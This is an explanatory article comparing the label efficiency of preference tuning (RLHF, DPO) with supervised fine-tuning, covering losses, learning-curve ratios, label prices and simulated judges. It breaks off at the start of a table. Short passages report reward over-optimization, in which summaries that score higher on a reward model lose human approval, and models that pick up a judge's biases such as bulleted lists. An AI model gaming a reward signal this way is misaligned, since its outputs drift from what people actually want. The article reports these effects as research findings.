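# Data and feedback efficiency of interactive preference-driven fine-tuning compared with supervised fine-tuning

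## Written answers, comparisons and the feedback loop

Fine-tuning is further training of a language model, after its general training, to make it behave in a particular way. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), people write the answers they want and the model learns to imitate them. In preference tuning, the model usually writes the answers and people only choose the better of two. Choosing between two answers tends to take less work than writing one, so researchers have long hoped that preference tuning would match the quality of SFT with less human effort. Whether it does depends a good deal on what counts as effort and what the result is compared with.

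### What fine-tuning changes

A language model assigns probabilities to text. Given a prompt and the beginning of an answer, it computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, write the probability of a whole answer as a product of these steps:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x)\cdot \pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_1)\cdots \pi_\theta(y_T \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{T-1})$$

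Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the answer, $T$ is the answer's length in tokens, and $y_1$ to $y_T$ are its tokens in order. Each factor is the probability of one token given the prompt and the tokens before it. The model is $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ is its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the study of learning from rewards, call $\pi_\theta$ a policy.

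Pretraining sets a model's parameters by training it to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. The pretrained model continues text well but does not reliably answer users. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large pretrained model. Given the opening of a sentence about who was US president in 2006, the model names George W. Bush, then rambles on about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar. Fine-tuning adjusts the pretrained parameters to make useful answers more probable and such rambling less probable.

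### A demonstration and a comparison

Suppose Ines wants a model to write her emails the way she would. She likes them short, with the news first and no pleasantries. She can teach the model with demonstrations or comparisons. A demonstration is a prompt with a written answer, and a comparison is a judgment of which of two answers is better.

| | Demonstration | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Tell Mr Okafor the translation will come on Thursday, not Tuesday. | The same |
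| Answer or answers | Ines writes: "Dear Mr Okafor, the translation will reach you on Thursday, not Tuesday. The glossary needed more work. Ines" | The model writes draft A: "I hope this email finds you well! I wanted to reach out with a quick update…" and draft B: "Dear Mr Okafor, there is a delay with the translation. You will have it on Thursday. Best regards, Ines" |
| Ines's work | Composing an email | Reading two drafts and picking B |
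| What the label records | Every word of an email she would send | That B beats A |

Ines would have put the date first, and her choice of B does not record that. A comparison takes little effort, but it carries at most one bit of information and can only rank answers the model has generated.

### Learning from demonstrations

SFT makes the written answers more probable. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, give its loss, the quantity that training drives down:

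$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

$D$ is the set of demonstrations and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over it. The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so each token of Ines's email adds its own term to the loss. A token the model already gave a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1, and one it gave a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6.

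That is a lot of signal from one email, but not all of it is useful. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) points out that this loss does not distinguish important errors from trivial ones, so it can penalize a wrong weekday no more than a harmless synonym. The loss also pushes the model toward every demonstration, including the poor ones. During training the model continues Ines's sentences, but afterwards it has to continue its own, and an early mistake can lead to text unlike anything in the demonstrations. Jiang and colleagues describe the resulting compounding errors as a weakness SFT shares with older forms of imitation learning.

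### From choices to scores

A comparison offers no text to imitate, so training needs some way of turning choices into numbers. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. It supposes that each answer has a hidden score $r(x,y)$ and that the gap between two scores fixes how often people prefer one answer to the other:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma(\Delta), \qquad \Delta = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$$

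The sign $\succ$ means "is preferred to", $\Delta$ is the gap between the two scores, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half, a gap of 1 gives 73 percent and a gap of 2 gives 88 percent. Chess ratings work the same way. Only gaps matter, so adding ten points to every answer's score would not change the probabilities.

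A reward model is a network that estimates this score. Developers commonly build it from the SFT model by replacing the last layer with one that outputs a single number. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, state its loss as

$$\mathcal{L}_{R}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $\phi$ stands for the reward model's parameters, $D$ is now a set of comparisons, $y_w$ is the answer that won and $y_l$ the one that lost. If the reward model scores Ines's draft B one point above draft A, the pair adds 0.31 to the loss. With the scores the other way round it adds 1.31, and training pulls them apart in the right direction.

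### The reference model and the KL penalty

Once a reward model exists, it can score any number of new drafts without another minute of Ines's time. This is how a modest number of comparisons can go a long way, and it is also where the method tends to break. The next stage trains the language model to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

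The first term is the average score of the model's own answers to prompts from $D$. In the second term, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before preference tuning, normally the SFT model. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the model's own answers. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge, and $\beta$ sets the weight of this term.

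Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the model's answers varied, when they might otherwise collapse into one high-scoring pattern, and it keeps them close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on. To test what happens when the penalty is too weak, they trained summarizing models against one reward model at a range of penalty strengths and had people judge the summaries. A little optimization improved the summaries. With more, human approval fell while predicted approval did not, until the reward model's scores were inversely related to people's preferences. A reward model for Ines that had learned to favor shorter emails might end up favoring three-word ones.

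### DPO: the same comparisons without a reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, skips the separate reward model. Their starting point is that the objective above has an exact solution. For any reward $r$, the best policy is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,r(x,y)\Big)$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. In practice nobody can compute $Z(x)$ cheaply, since it runs over every possible answer. But one can solve the equation for the reward, which gives $r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the gap between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that gap $Z(x)$ cancels. Putting the trained model $\pi_\theta$ in the place of $\pi^*$ yields the DPO loss:

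$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

$$s_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

This loss has the same form as the reward-model loss, but replaces $r_\phi$ with a new score $s_\theta$, which measures how much more probable an answer has become than it was under the reference model. Training raises the winner's probability relative to the loser's, and gives the most weight to pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order.

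The parameter $\beta$ still controls how far the model moves. With $\beta = 0.1$, the ratio of B's probability to A's must grow about a million-fold for the model to reach an 80 percent preference for Ines's draft B. If both drafts are forty tokens long, each token of B need only become 19 percent more likely and each token of A 16 percent less likely. With $\beta = 1$, the ratio would only have to grow four-fold.

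### One round of the loop

Nothing so far requires more than one pass. A preference loop repeats the process with a changing model:

1. A prompt comes in, say a request to turn down a job.
2. The current model writes two drafts. They differ because it draws its tokens at random.
3. Ines, or another judge, picks the better one.
4. Training updates the model on this and other comparisons, with DPO or by way of a reward model.
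5. The updated model answers new prompts, and the next comparisons are between its new drafts.

The case for looping lies in the last step. By the third round the model may have dropped "I hope this email finds you well", and Ines can spend her judgments on whether the date comes first. (In self-play methods a written demonstration takes the winner's place, and no one judges at all.)

Published systems have repeated the feedback loop less than diagrams of them suggest. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a cycle that can run continuously, but most of its comparisons were between answers from SFT models, with some from models already tuned on preferences. Stiennon and colleagues sent labelers large batches and retrained on all the data collected up to that point.

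### Offline, online, on-policy, off-policy

Offline training uses a fixed set of judged answers, while online training uses answers that the changing model writes and that are judged during training. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) tests a range between the two by varying the number of training steps between refreshes of the model that writes the answers. Refreshing after every step is fully online, and never refreshing is offline. Much work called "online" falls between the two because, as *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) notes, it gathers data in batches after each update.

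Data is on-policy if its answers come from the model in training, in its current or a recent state, and off-policy otherwise. Ines's own emails are off-policy, and so are drafts by another company's model. This distinction is separate from whether training is online or offline. If Ines judges a thousand drafts by her own model and training then runs on that fixed set, the training is offline, but the data starts out on-policy and becomes less so as the model changes. The standard DPO recipe works this way at best. Rafailov and colleagues observe that practitioners would like to reuse public sets of comparisons, whose answers often come from a different model.

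*Ultra-DPO* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured the effects of staleness by running offline DPO on HH-RLHF, a public set of human comparisons. As the model moved away from the reference, it became steadily better at telling winners from losers in pairs it had not seen. But its win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge preferred its answers to the reference model's, rose and then fell. A model trained on fresh answers scored by a reward model showed no such fall over the range tested, although at small distances from the reference DPO did better for the same KL. The experiment covers one dataset and served to motivate the paper's own hybrid method.

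He and colleagues also point out that in the pipeline with a reward model, people label only a fixed set of answers, and the reward model scores all the new ones generated during training. Online DPO often works the same way, so training can be fully online without any new human judgments, which matters for any count of human effort.

### Where the claim of economy comes from

The idea that this kind of feedback is economical predates its use on language models. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) listed being "economical with user feedback" among its aims. The researchers trained agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games. People watched two clips of behavior, each one or two seconds long, and took three to five seconds to choose the better one. A reward model learned from these choices, using the Bradley-Terry formula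 and assuming a 10 percent chance that a person responded at random.

On eight simulated robotics tasks, training on 700 human comparisons nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning with access to the true reward. On seven Atari games, training on 5,500 comparisons equaled or beat the baseline on some games but never got past the first level of Qbert. The researchers also taught a one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons in under an hour. They estimated that 5,000 labels cost about $36 and the computing about $25.

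People in these experiments gave feedback on less than 1 percent of the agent's interactions, a saving compared with having a person score every step by hand. The baseline was a program that received the true reward at every step. The experiments did not include a comparison with imitation because they were aimed at behavior that people can recognize but not demonstrate, such as a backflip by a one-legged robot. Ines, by contrast, can demonstrate her task by writing an email. The paper did supply early evidence for collecting feedback throughout training. When simulated labels all came from the start of training, performance was poor, and on Pong the player sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score.

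Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to text in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). They reported success "with very little data" at continuing passages in a given style, but their summarization models were "smart copiers" of the source.

Stiennon and colleagues returned to summarization in 2020, using 64,832 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. They trained their SFT baselines on roughly 117,000 summaries written by the posts' authors. People preferred summaries from a feedback-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters over the authors' summaries 61 percent of the time. They preferred summaries from an SFT model ten times larger 43 percent of the time. Summary length accounts for part of the feedback-trained models' advantage, about a third of it at 6.7 billion parameters.

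This result compares feedback with SFT, but the two did not take equal effort. The feedback model had first been through SFT on the same Reddit summaries, so its comparisons were in addition to the demonstrations. Reddit users wrote the summaries without pay and with varying care, while trained, paid labelers made the comparisons. The comparisons in the training set took thousands of labeler hours. Even two thousand hours would mean almost two minutes per comparison, whereas Christiano and colleagues needed only a few seconds for a clip.

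Ouyang and colleagues then applied the recipe to general instructions and called the result InstructGPT. Their SFT training set contained 12,725 prompts with demonstrations. For the reward model, labelers ranked between four and nine answers to each of 33,207 prompts. A ranking of four answers contains 6 comparisons and a ranking of nine contains 36, so the total is between about 200,000 and 1.2 million. Neither the number of demonstrations nor the number of comparisons directly measures the labelers' work. The team generated several demonstrations from one written instruction by reshuffling its examples, and the comparisons within a ranking overlap so much that the reward model overfitted when trained on them as separate items.

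In the best-known result, labelers preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. This GPT-3 had no fine-tuning, so the result shows the combined effect of demonstrations and comparisons. To isolate the effect of the comparisons, InstructGPT can be compared with the 175-billion-parameter SFT model, which lacked only the ranking work and the reinforcement learning. InstructGPT won 73.4 percent of the time. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two public collections of language tasks. Both of those models lost to the SFT baseline, which used only 12,725 prompts, which suggests that the kind of demonstration mattered far more than the number.

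Later writers often repeated the claim in a simpler form. Rafailov and colleagues call relative judgments "often easier to collect than expert demonstrations", which concerns the effort of collecting each label, not how many labels a model needs. The survey *Interactive Natural Language Processing* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) goes further, citing work by Ramamurthy and others for the view that learning from feedback is more data-efficient than supervised methods. Stiennon and colleagues had been more careful. They wrote that a fair test would have meant spending a similar amount of labeler time on high-quality demonstrations and fine-tuning a model on those. They judged this prohibitively expensive and did not do it. Without that baseline, their data cannot yield a label-saving ratio, which is the number of labels SFT would need for the same performance divided by the number the feedback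 method used.

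## How label savings are measured

To determine whether one training method needs fewer labels than another, researchers compare their learning curves, which show how well each method's model performs after a given number of labels. They can compare the models' performance at a fixed number of labels, or the number of labels each method needs to reach a fixed level of performance. The same experiment can show a modest difference by the first measure and a very large one by the second.

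### Reading two learning curves

Let $w(n)$ be a model's win rate after training on $n$ labels. The gain at a fixed number of labels is the vertical distance between the curves:

$$G(n) = w_{\text{loop}}(n) - w_{\text{base}}(n)$$

The label-saving ratio compares the curves horizontally, at a target win rate $w^*$ that each method needs $N(w^*)$ labels to reach:

$$R(w^*) = \frac{N_{\text{base}}(w^*)}{N_{\text{loop}}(w^*)}$$

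If a preference loop reaches 70 percent with 2,000 labels and the baseline takes 6,000, the ratio is 3.

Researchers seldom train enough models to read both numbers off directly, so they fit a curve to the points they have. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, used this one:

$$w(n) = 1 - 0.5\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

Here $a$ is the number of labels at which the model wins half the time against the reference model, and the exponent $b$ sets how fast it improves from there. Using ten times as many labels multiplies the share of prompts the model loses by $10^{-b}$, so that share falls by about a fifth if $b$ is 0.1 and by more than a third if $b$ is 0.2.

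Now give each method its own $a$ and $b$, and suppose the loop has used $n$ labels. The baseline matches it when the two win rates are equal. The 1 and the 0.5 drop out, which leaves

$$\left(\frac{N_{\text{base}}}{a_{\text{base}}}\right)^{b_{\text{base}}} = \left(\frac{n}{a_{\text{loop}}}\right)^{b_{\text{loop}}} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad N_{\text{base}} = a_{\text{base}}\left(\frac{n}{a_{\text{loop}}}\right)^{b_{\text{loop}}/b_{\text{base}}}$$

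The label-saving ratio is $N_{\text{base}}$ divided by $n$. As an invented example, suppose $a$ is 100 for both methods, and $b$ is 0.2 for the loop and 0.1 for the baseline. The baseline then needs $n^2/100$ labels to match what the loop achieves with $n$.

| Labels | Loop's win rate | Baseline's win rate | Gain in points | Labels the baseline needs to match the loop | Label-saving ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
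| 100 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0 | 100 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 68.5% | 60.3% | 8.2 | 10,000 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 80.1% | 68.5% | 11.6 | 1,000,000 | 100 |
| 100,000 | 87.4% | 74.9% | 12.5 | 100,000,000 | 1,000 |

A reported saving of 10, 100 or 1,000 times could each be accurate for these two methods, so the figure means little without the number of labels, or the win rate, at which it was measured. Between the last two rows, the ratio grows tenfold while the gain rises by less than one point, because the baseline's curve is by then so flat that each further point requires an enormous number of labels. The ratio is the same everywhere only when both methods have the same $b$, and it then equals $a_{\text{base}}/a_{\text{loop}}$.

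A flat baseline also makes the ratio sensitive to small differences in win rate. If the baseline's $b$ is 0.11 instead of 0.10, its win rate at 10,000 labels rises from 68.5 to 69.9 percent, and the ratio at that point falls from 100 to 43. Ordinary evaluations can easily miss a difference of 1.4 points. In *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a framework for testing preference methods cheaply, win rates over 805 instructions have an uncertainty of about 1.7 points either way.

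Extrapolation makes estimates of label savings less reliable. Asghari and colleagues measured a more than 10-fold saving over offline preference tuning when their method used just under 20,000 labels, and projected a 1,000-fold saving at a million labels. The projection compares their method with a baseline trained on a billion labels, 5,000 times the 200,000 they tried.

The fitted formula also assumes that any method would approach a 100 percent win rate with enough labels, but real curves often level off well below that. If a baseline levels off at 75 percent, the ratio grows without limit as the target approaches 75 percent and is undefined above it, because no number of labels will get the baseline there. A researcher can then report only a lower bound, which is the largest number of labels tried on the baseline divided by the number the loop needed.

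The number of labels needed to reach a given win rate can be unknown or ambiguous. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes et al., 2026) has examples of both. It compares human preference data with preference data generated by models. Every model went through SFT and then DPO, so the baseline was the same training on human data. On summarization, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 reached a win rate of 72 percent with synthetic data. With human data it reached 59 percent at $13,000, where the curve ends, so the experiment doesn't show how much human data would reach 72 percent. Qwen-2.5-7B won 41 percent of the time with no fine-tuning, 20 percent after 230 human-labeled examples and 42 percent after 6,000. The number of labels it needs to reach 41 percent could therefore be counted as either zero or nearly 6,000.

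The gain at a fixed number of labels is always defined, so it is the safer figure to report. However, readers need the learning curves to decide how many labels to buy.

### Three baselines

The label-saving ratio also depends on what stands in its numerator. Three baselines are common, and each isolates a different thing.

SFT on demonstrations is the baseline when deciding whether to pay people to write answers or to compare them. One side of this ratio counts demonstrations and the other counts comparisons, so a ratio of 1 means that one comparison was as useful as one demonstration. Most preference tuning also starts from an SFT model, so both sides include some demonstrations.

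When the baseline is offline preference tuning, the label count for both methods is the number of comparisons. A large saving then shows that fresh answers help, but it doesn't show whether comparisons of any kind beat demonstrations.

The narrowest baseline is random selection of pairs. Both methods may run the same online loop with the same judge and differ only in how they choose which pairs to judge. The label saving then measures the value of active selection, which means choosing pairs by how much the model should learn from a judgment on them.

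Multiplying savings that were measured at different win rates can give the wrong total. Suppose one team finds that offline preference tuning reaches a win rate of about 60 percent with 1,000 comparisons, where SFT takes 2,000 demonstrations, a saving of a factor of 2. Another team finds that an online loop saves a factor of 10 over offline tuning, measured at 68 percent. Multiplying the two gives a saving of a factor of 20 for the loop over SFT. But if the online and offline curves are those in the table above, the loop reaches 60 percent with 316 comparisons, so its saving over SFT at that level is 2,000/316, or about 6. The saving at 68 percent can't be worked out from these results, and SFT may never reach that win rate.

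In algebra, the multiplication looks like this:

$$\frac{N_{\text{SFT}}(w^*)}{N_{\text{offline}}(w^*)}\times\frac{N_{\text{offline}}(w^*)}{N_{\text{loop}}(w^*)} = \frac{N_{\text{SFT}}(w^*)}{N_{\text{loop}}(w^*)}$$

The middle terms cancel only if they are equal, which requires both experiments to use the same target, model, prompts, judge and version of offline tuning. Separate papers almost never share all of these. Savings from different techniques may also overlap. Fresh answers and active selection both save labels partly by avoiding pairs from which the model would learn nothing, so adding one to a loop that already uses the other probably saves fewer labels than it would on its own.

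### What the count leaves out

Most label counts begin after supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Asghari and colleagues started all their methods from a Gemma model that had already been through SFT, and *AlpacaFarm* used 10,000 demonstrations for SFT before collecting 10,000 comparisons. Leaving out the SFT demonstrations is fair when both methods start from the same SFT model. When SFT is itself the baseline, leaving them out understates the labels that preference tuning needs, by half in the case of *AlpacaFarm*.

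When a model does the judging, the label count usually also omits the labels used to train that model. Asghari and colleagues took their choices from a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback, which their figure of 20,000 labels does not include. A team that already has such a judge can reasonably leave that feedback out of its count, but a team with a new task and no judge would have to collect feedback to train one first.

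Tuning hyperparameters also takes labels, which people rarely count. *AlpacaFarm* reports paying crowdworkers $3,000 for its 10,000 training comparisons and $242 for each evaluation of a finished model. At those prices, a dozen evaluations cost about as much as the whole training set, and tuning the learning rate and the weight of the KL penalty can easily take a dozen.

Labels used to develop and select models are easy to overlook when a simulated judge supplies them. Asghari and colleagues developed their methods by trial and error. For the offline baseline, they saved the model every 160 updates and kept the version that won most often on 1,000 test prompts. A run of 200,000 labels in batches of 64 produces about 20 versions, so choosing among them takes about 20,000 extra judgments, as many as their best method used for training. Counting these judgments would raise the baseline's total,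 so leaving them out makes the saving look smaller.

Label counts also leave out computing. The online method of Asghari and colleagues generates 32 answers for every label, sixteen to a prompt that is judged and sixteen to another that is not. The judge sees only two of them. This computing matters more when labels are cheap. Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, put the cost of training at $0.00002 to $0.0003 per example for models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. That is negligible compared with a human label at 50 cents or more, but the upper figure is almost a third of the price of a synthetic label at a tenth of a cent.

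Wang and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that their budgets exclude computing and experimental search. Search can cost more than the data. Banerjee and colleagues used about 9,650 GPU-hours across all their experiments. At rental prices above about 33 cents per GPU-hour, that would cost more than the $3,193 at which they valued their two synthetic datasets.

### Simulated annotators and shared judges

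Plotting a learning curve requires a trained model for every point, and an online loop requires new labels for every run. Paying human labelers for this quickly becomes unaffordable. Much of the research on label savings therefore uses simulated annotators: the experimenter shows a language model a prompt and two answers, asks which answer is better, and treats the reply as a human label.

*AlpacaFarm* built thirteen simulated annotators from different models and instructions, and for training it flipped a quarter of their choices at random to imitate human inconsistency. Without the flips, the simulated choices agreed with the majority of three people 65 percent of the time, while a fourth person agreed with that majority 66 percent of the time. A thousand simulated judgments cost $12, compared with $300 for human ones.

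The simulation also put methods in nearly the same order as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.98 out of a possible 1. That is enough for choosing between methods. A label-saving ratio asks for more, since it depends on the exact height and slope of each curve. The team's human and simulated win rates, all measured against an OpenAI model called Davinci003, show where the trouble lies:

| Model | Win rate, simulated | Win rate, human |
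|---|---|---|
| SFT on 10,000 demonstrations | 36.7% | 44.3% |
| SFT on 52,000 demonstrations | 39.2% | 40.7% |
| SFT on 10,000 demonstrations, then reinforcement learning on 10,000 comparisons | 46.8% | 55.1% |

Comparisons add about the same amount in both columns, 10.1 points in simulation and 10.8 with people. The levels differ by about 8 points, and the order of the two SFT models is reversed. The team did not consider this reversal a major mistake, and it isn't one for ranking methods, but it matters a great deal for measuring a saving over SFT. Extra demonstrations still help in the simulation, so SFT might reach a somewhat higher target with enough of them. The human judgments suggest that SFT may already have peaked, in which case the ratio at any higher target would be undefined. The differences are small compared with the uncertainty, so neither interpretation is reliable.

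Simulated judges can also be too consistent. A single human judgment disagreed with the majority of three in 35 percent of cases, compared with 10 percent for one GPT-4 annotator. Training on that annotator's judgments did not show the over-optimization that appeared with human labels. Inconsistency also reduces how much each label can teach. If a quarter of the choices flip at random, a comparison carries at most 0.19 bits of information instead of one. A consistent simulator therefore probably makes comparisons look more label-efficient relative to SFT than they would be with human judges. When both methods learn from the same simulated comparisons, both benefit, and it is hard to say whether the ratio of labels they need will rise or fall.

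A further problem arises when the same judge labels the training data and scores the finished models, as in the experiments of Asghari and colleagues. If the judge favors bulleted lists, a model trained on its choices learns to write them, and the judge then scores them as a sign of quality. An SFT baseline doesn't get this advantage, because its demonstrations reflect the preferences of the people who wrote them. Two preference methods both get it, but the one that learns faster from the judge will also pick up the judge's biases faster. The resulting ratio therefore measures how efficiently a method learns that judge's preferences. Only an independent evaluation can show how much of the measured savings would remain if people judged the outputs.

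Using two different models does not fully solve this. *Preference Leakage* (2025) finds that contamination is widespread when the judge is related to the model that generated the training data, and that judges have difficulty detecting it. As a precaution, Banerjee and colleagues used a Qwen model to label training pairs and an OpenAI model to score results, and two of the researchers judged 50 of the test comparisons for each task. On helpfulness, the scoring model agreed with the two researchers 72 and 76 percent of the time, and they agreed with each other 80 percent of the time. On summarization, it agreed with them 78 and 66 percent of the time, and they agreed with each other only 60 percent of the time. With 50 comparisons, these percentages could be off by a dozen points. Still, if two informed people disagree on 40 percent of summary comparisons, "matched performance" is a rather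 imprecise standard.

### What a label costs

Converting labels to money ought to put demonstrations and comparisons on one scale, but the published prices are shakier than they look.

Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) priced labels for their experiments in *Balancing the Budget* on dividing a budget between SFT and preference tuning. For grade-school math problems, they paid $0.0023 per demonstration and $0.0011 per comparison for labels from OpenAI's GPT-4o. For human labels, they used prices from earlier papers of $0.50 to $1.00 per demonstration and $0.67 per comparison.

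The price used for a human demonstration comes from *Dynabench* (2021), which describes a platform for building difficult test sets. It gives costs for three collections of examples for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Each example cost about $0.50 in the first collection, $0.64 in the second and close to $1.00 in the third, where workers had to find examples that fooled a model. These workers were not writing chatbot answers, which are normally much longer.

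The 67 cents for a human comparison is an estimate from *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), not an amount anyone paid. The paper multiplied the length of a typical summarization example, 304 words, by Google Cloud's list price for classification work, 11 cents per 50 words. The estimate leaves out annotator training and the higher rates experts charge. Wang and colleagues (2026) cite the same two papers for their human prices, so a good deal of budget research relies on these few numbers.

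Other prices for a human comparison vary widely:

- The *AlpacaFarm* team paid 30 cents. At its median wage of $21 an hour, that buys 51 seconds of work.
- In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project that built reward models from a large set of comparisons, trained annotators took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes per pair, at an estimated 10 to 70 cents.
- Banerjee and colleagues assumed $1.30. They divided the crowdworker bill of a 2022 project by the number of examples it produced.
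- In *JudgmentBench* (2026), experts made 1,530 comparisons and gave 1,539 scores in 242 hours. The estimated value of their time was $48,500, or about $16 per judgment.

The cost of synthetic comparisons also varies. Banerjee and colleagues paid 1.0 cent per comparison for helpfulness and 1.9 cents for summarization, nine to eighteen times what Raghavendra and colleagues paid. Banerjee and colleagues spent almost all of this on judging, because they collected 32 judge votes on every pair to reduce noise.

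### When comparisons pay

Let a demonstration cost $c_D$ and a comparison $c_C$, and suppose it takes $k$ comparisons to replace one demonstration without loss of performance. Comparisons are the cheaper choice when $k\,c_C < c_D$, or

$$k < \frac{c_D}{c_C}$$

Comparisons save labeling effort if the number needed to replace one demonstration takes less effort than the demonstration itself. If Ines takes two minutes to write an email and twenty seconds to choose between two drafts, she can make six comparisons in the time it takes to write one email. Comparisons therefore save her time if five or fewer teach the model as much as one written email.

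The number $k$ is the inverse of the label-saving ratio over SFT, with one adjustment. If preference tuning starts from an SFT model trained on $D_0$ demonstrations, Ines has to write those in either case, and the comparisons replace only the rest. With $N_C$ comparisons, and $N_D$ demonstrations for an SFT model of the same quality,

$$k = \frac{N_C}{N_D - D_0}$$

At the GPT-4o prices, the break-even point is 2.1 comparisons per demonstration, so comparisons save money if two of them can replace a demonstration. At the human prices, it is between 0.75 and 1.5, based on the figures Raghavendra and colleagues cite, although they describe the ratio as between 1 and 2. At the low end of the range from the cited figures, a comparison costs more than a demonstration and would have to improve the model more to be worth buying. That seems odd, since the main attraction of comparisons is that they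 are easy to give, and it probably reflects the mismatched sources of the two prices. Researchers who distrust the figures can test a range of price ratios. Raghavendra and colleagues simulated ratios from 10 down to 0.2, and Wang and colleagues from 10 down to 1.

Timing the same people on both tasks gives a better estimate of the break-even point. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021), labelers wrote summaries of passages from novels and also chose between summaries written by a model. Reading a passage took about 2.5 minutes, writing a summary 4 minutes and making a comparison 1.5 minutes. Including reading time, a demonstration took about 6.5 minutes and a comparison about 4, so comparisons save labeler time only if fewer than about 1.6 of them can replace one demonstration.

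Most of the work of comparing summaries was reading, so the team had labelers make three comparisons for each passage. This cut the estimated time per comparison to 2.3 minutes, and the actual time was 1.8 minutes. The break-even point rose to between 2.8 and 3.6. Each set of three comparisons provided slightly less information, at most 2.58 bits instead of 3, because it only ranked three summaries. The team also briefly had labelers write several demonstrations for each passage, but stopped because each labeler's summaries of the same passage were too similar.

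Wu and colleagues ran the test that Stiennon and colleagues had skipped a year earlier as too expensive. They trained a model with 6 billion parameters by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on about 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 demonstrations. For each of the models trained on 5,000 and 10,000 demonstrations, they then collected about the same number of comparisons, trained a reward model and ran one round of reinforcement learning. The model with 5,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons did about as well as SFT on 10,000 demonstrations. The one with 10,000 of each did significantly better than SFT on 20,000.

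In the smaller experiment, 5,000 comparisons replaced 5,000 demonstrations, so $k$ was about 1 and no labels were saved. The mixed data still took almost a third less time to label, about 730 hours compared with 1,080 for demonstrations alone, at 6.5 minutes per demonstration and 2.3 per comparison. In the larger experiment, the mixed data also took about a third less time and produced a better model. How many labels SFT would have needed to match that model is unknown, because the SFT curve was already flattening at 20,000. These results come from one task and one model size, but the baseline is SFT on demonstrations by the same trained labelers, which few other experiments have.

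In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators took 419 seconds to choose between two long answers to a difficult question, and 455 seconds when they also marked the passages they liked and disliked. A language model then rewrote each disliked passage, and each rewrite added another training pair, so one sitting produced an average of 10.4 pairs. The second procedure therefore uses ten times as much data as the first when measured in pairs, but takes 9 percent more of the annotators' time.

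## Dividing a fixed budget between written answers and comparisons

In the experiments with book summaries, labelers made about as many comparisons as demonstrations, and the researchers tried no other mix. A team with a budget for 10,000 labels could instead buy 1,000 demonstrations and 9,000 comparisons, or only demonstrations. Two large sets of experiments have tested a range of such splits. Raghavendra and colleagues found in 2025 that 5,000 well-divided labels could match 20,000 badly divided ones. Wang and colleagues found in 2026 that more than half of the possible splits come within 10 percent of the best result. These findings can both be right, though they seem to disagree, because at these budgets a fourfold difference in labels may change performance by only a few percent.

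### Five splits on four tasks

Raghavendra and colleagues chose four tasks and fine-tuned separate models for each:

| Task | Demonstrations | Comparisons | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization | Reddit users' own summaries | Human choices between two summaries | Win rate against reference summaries |
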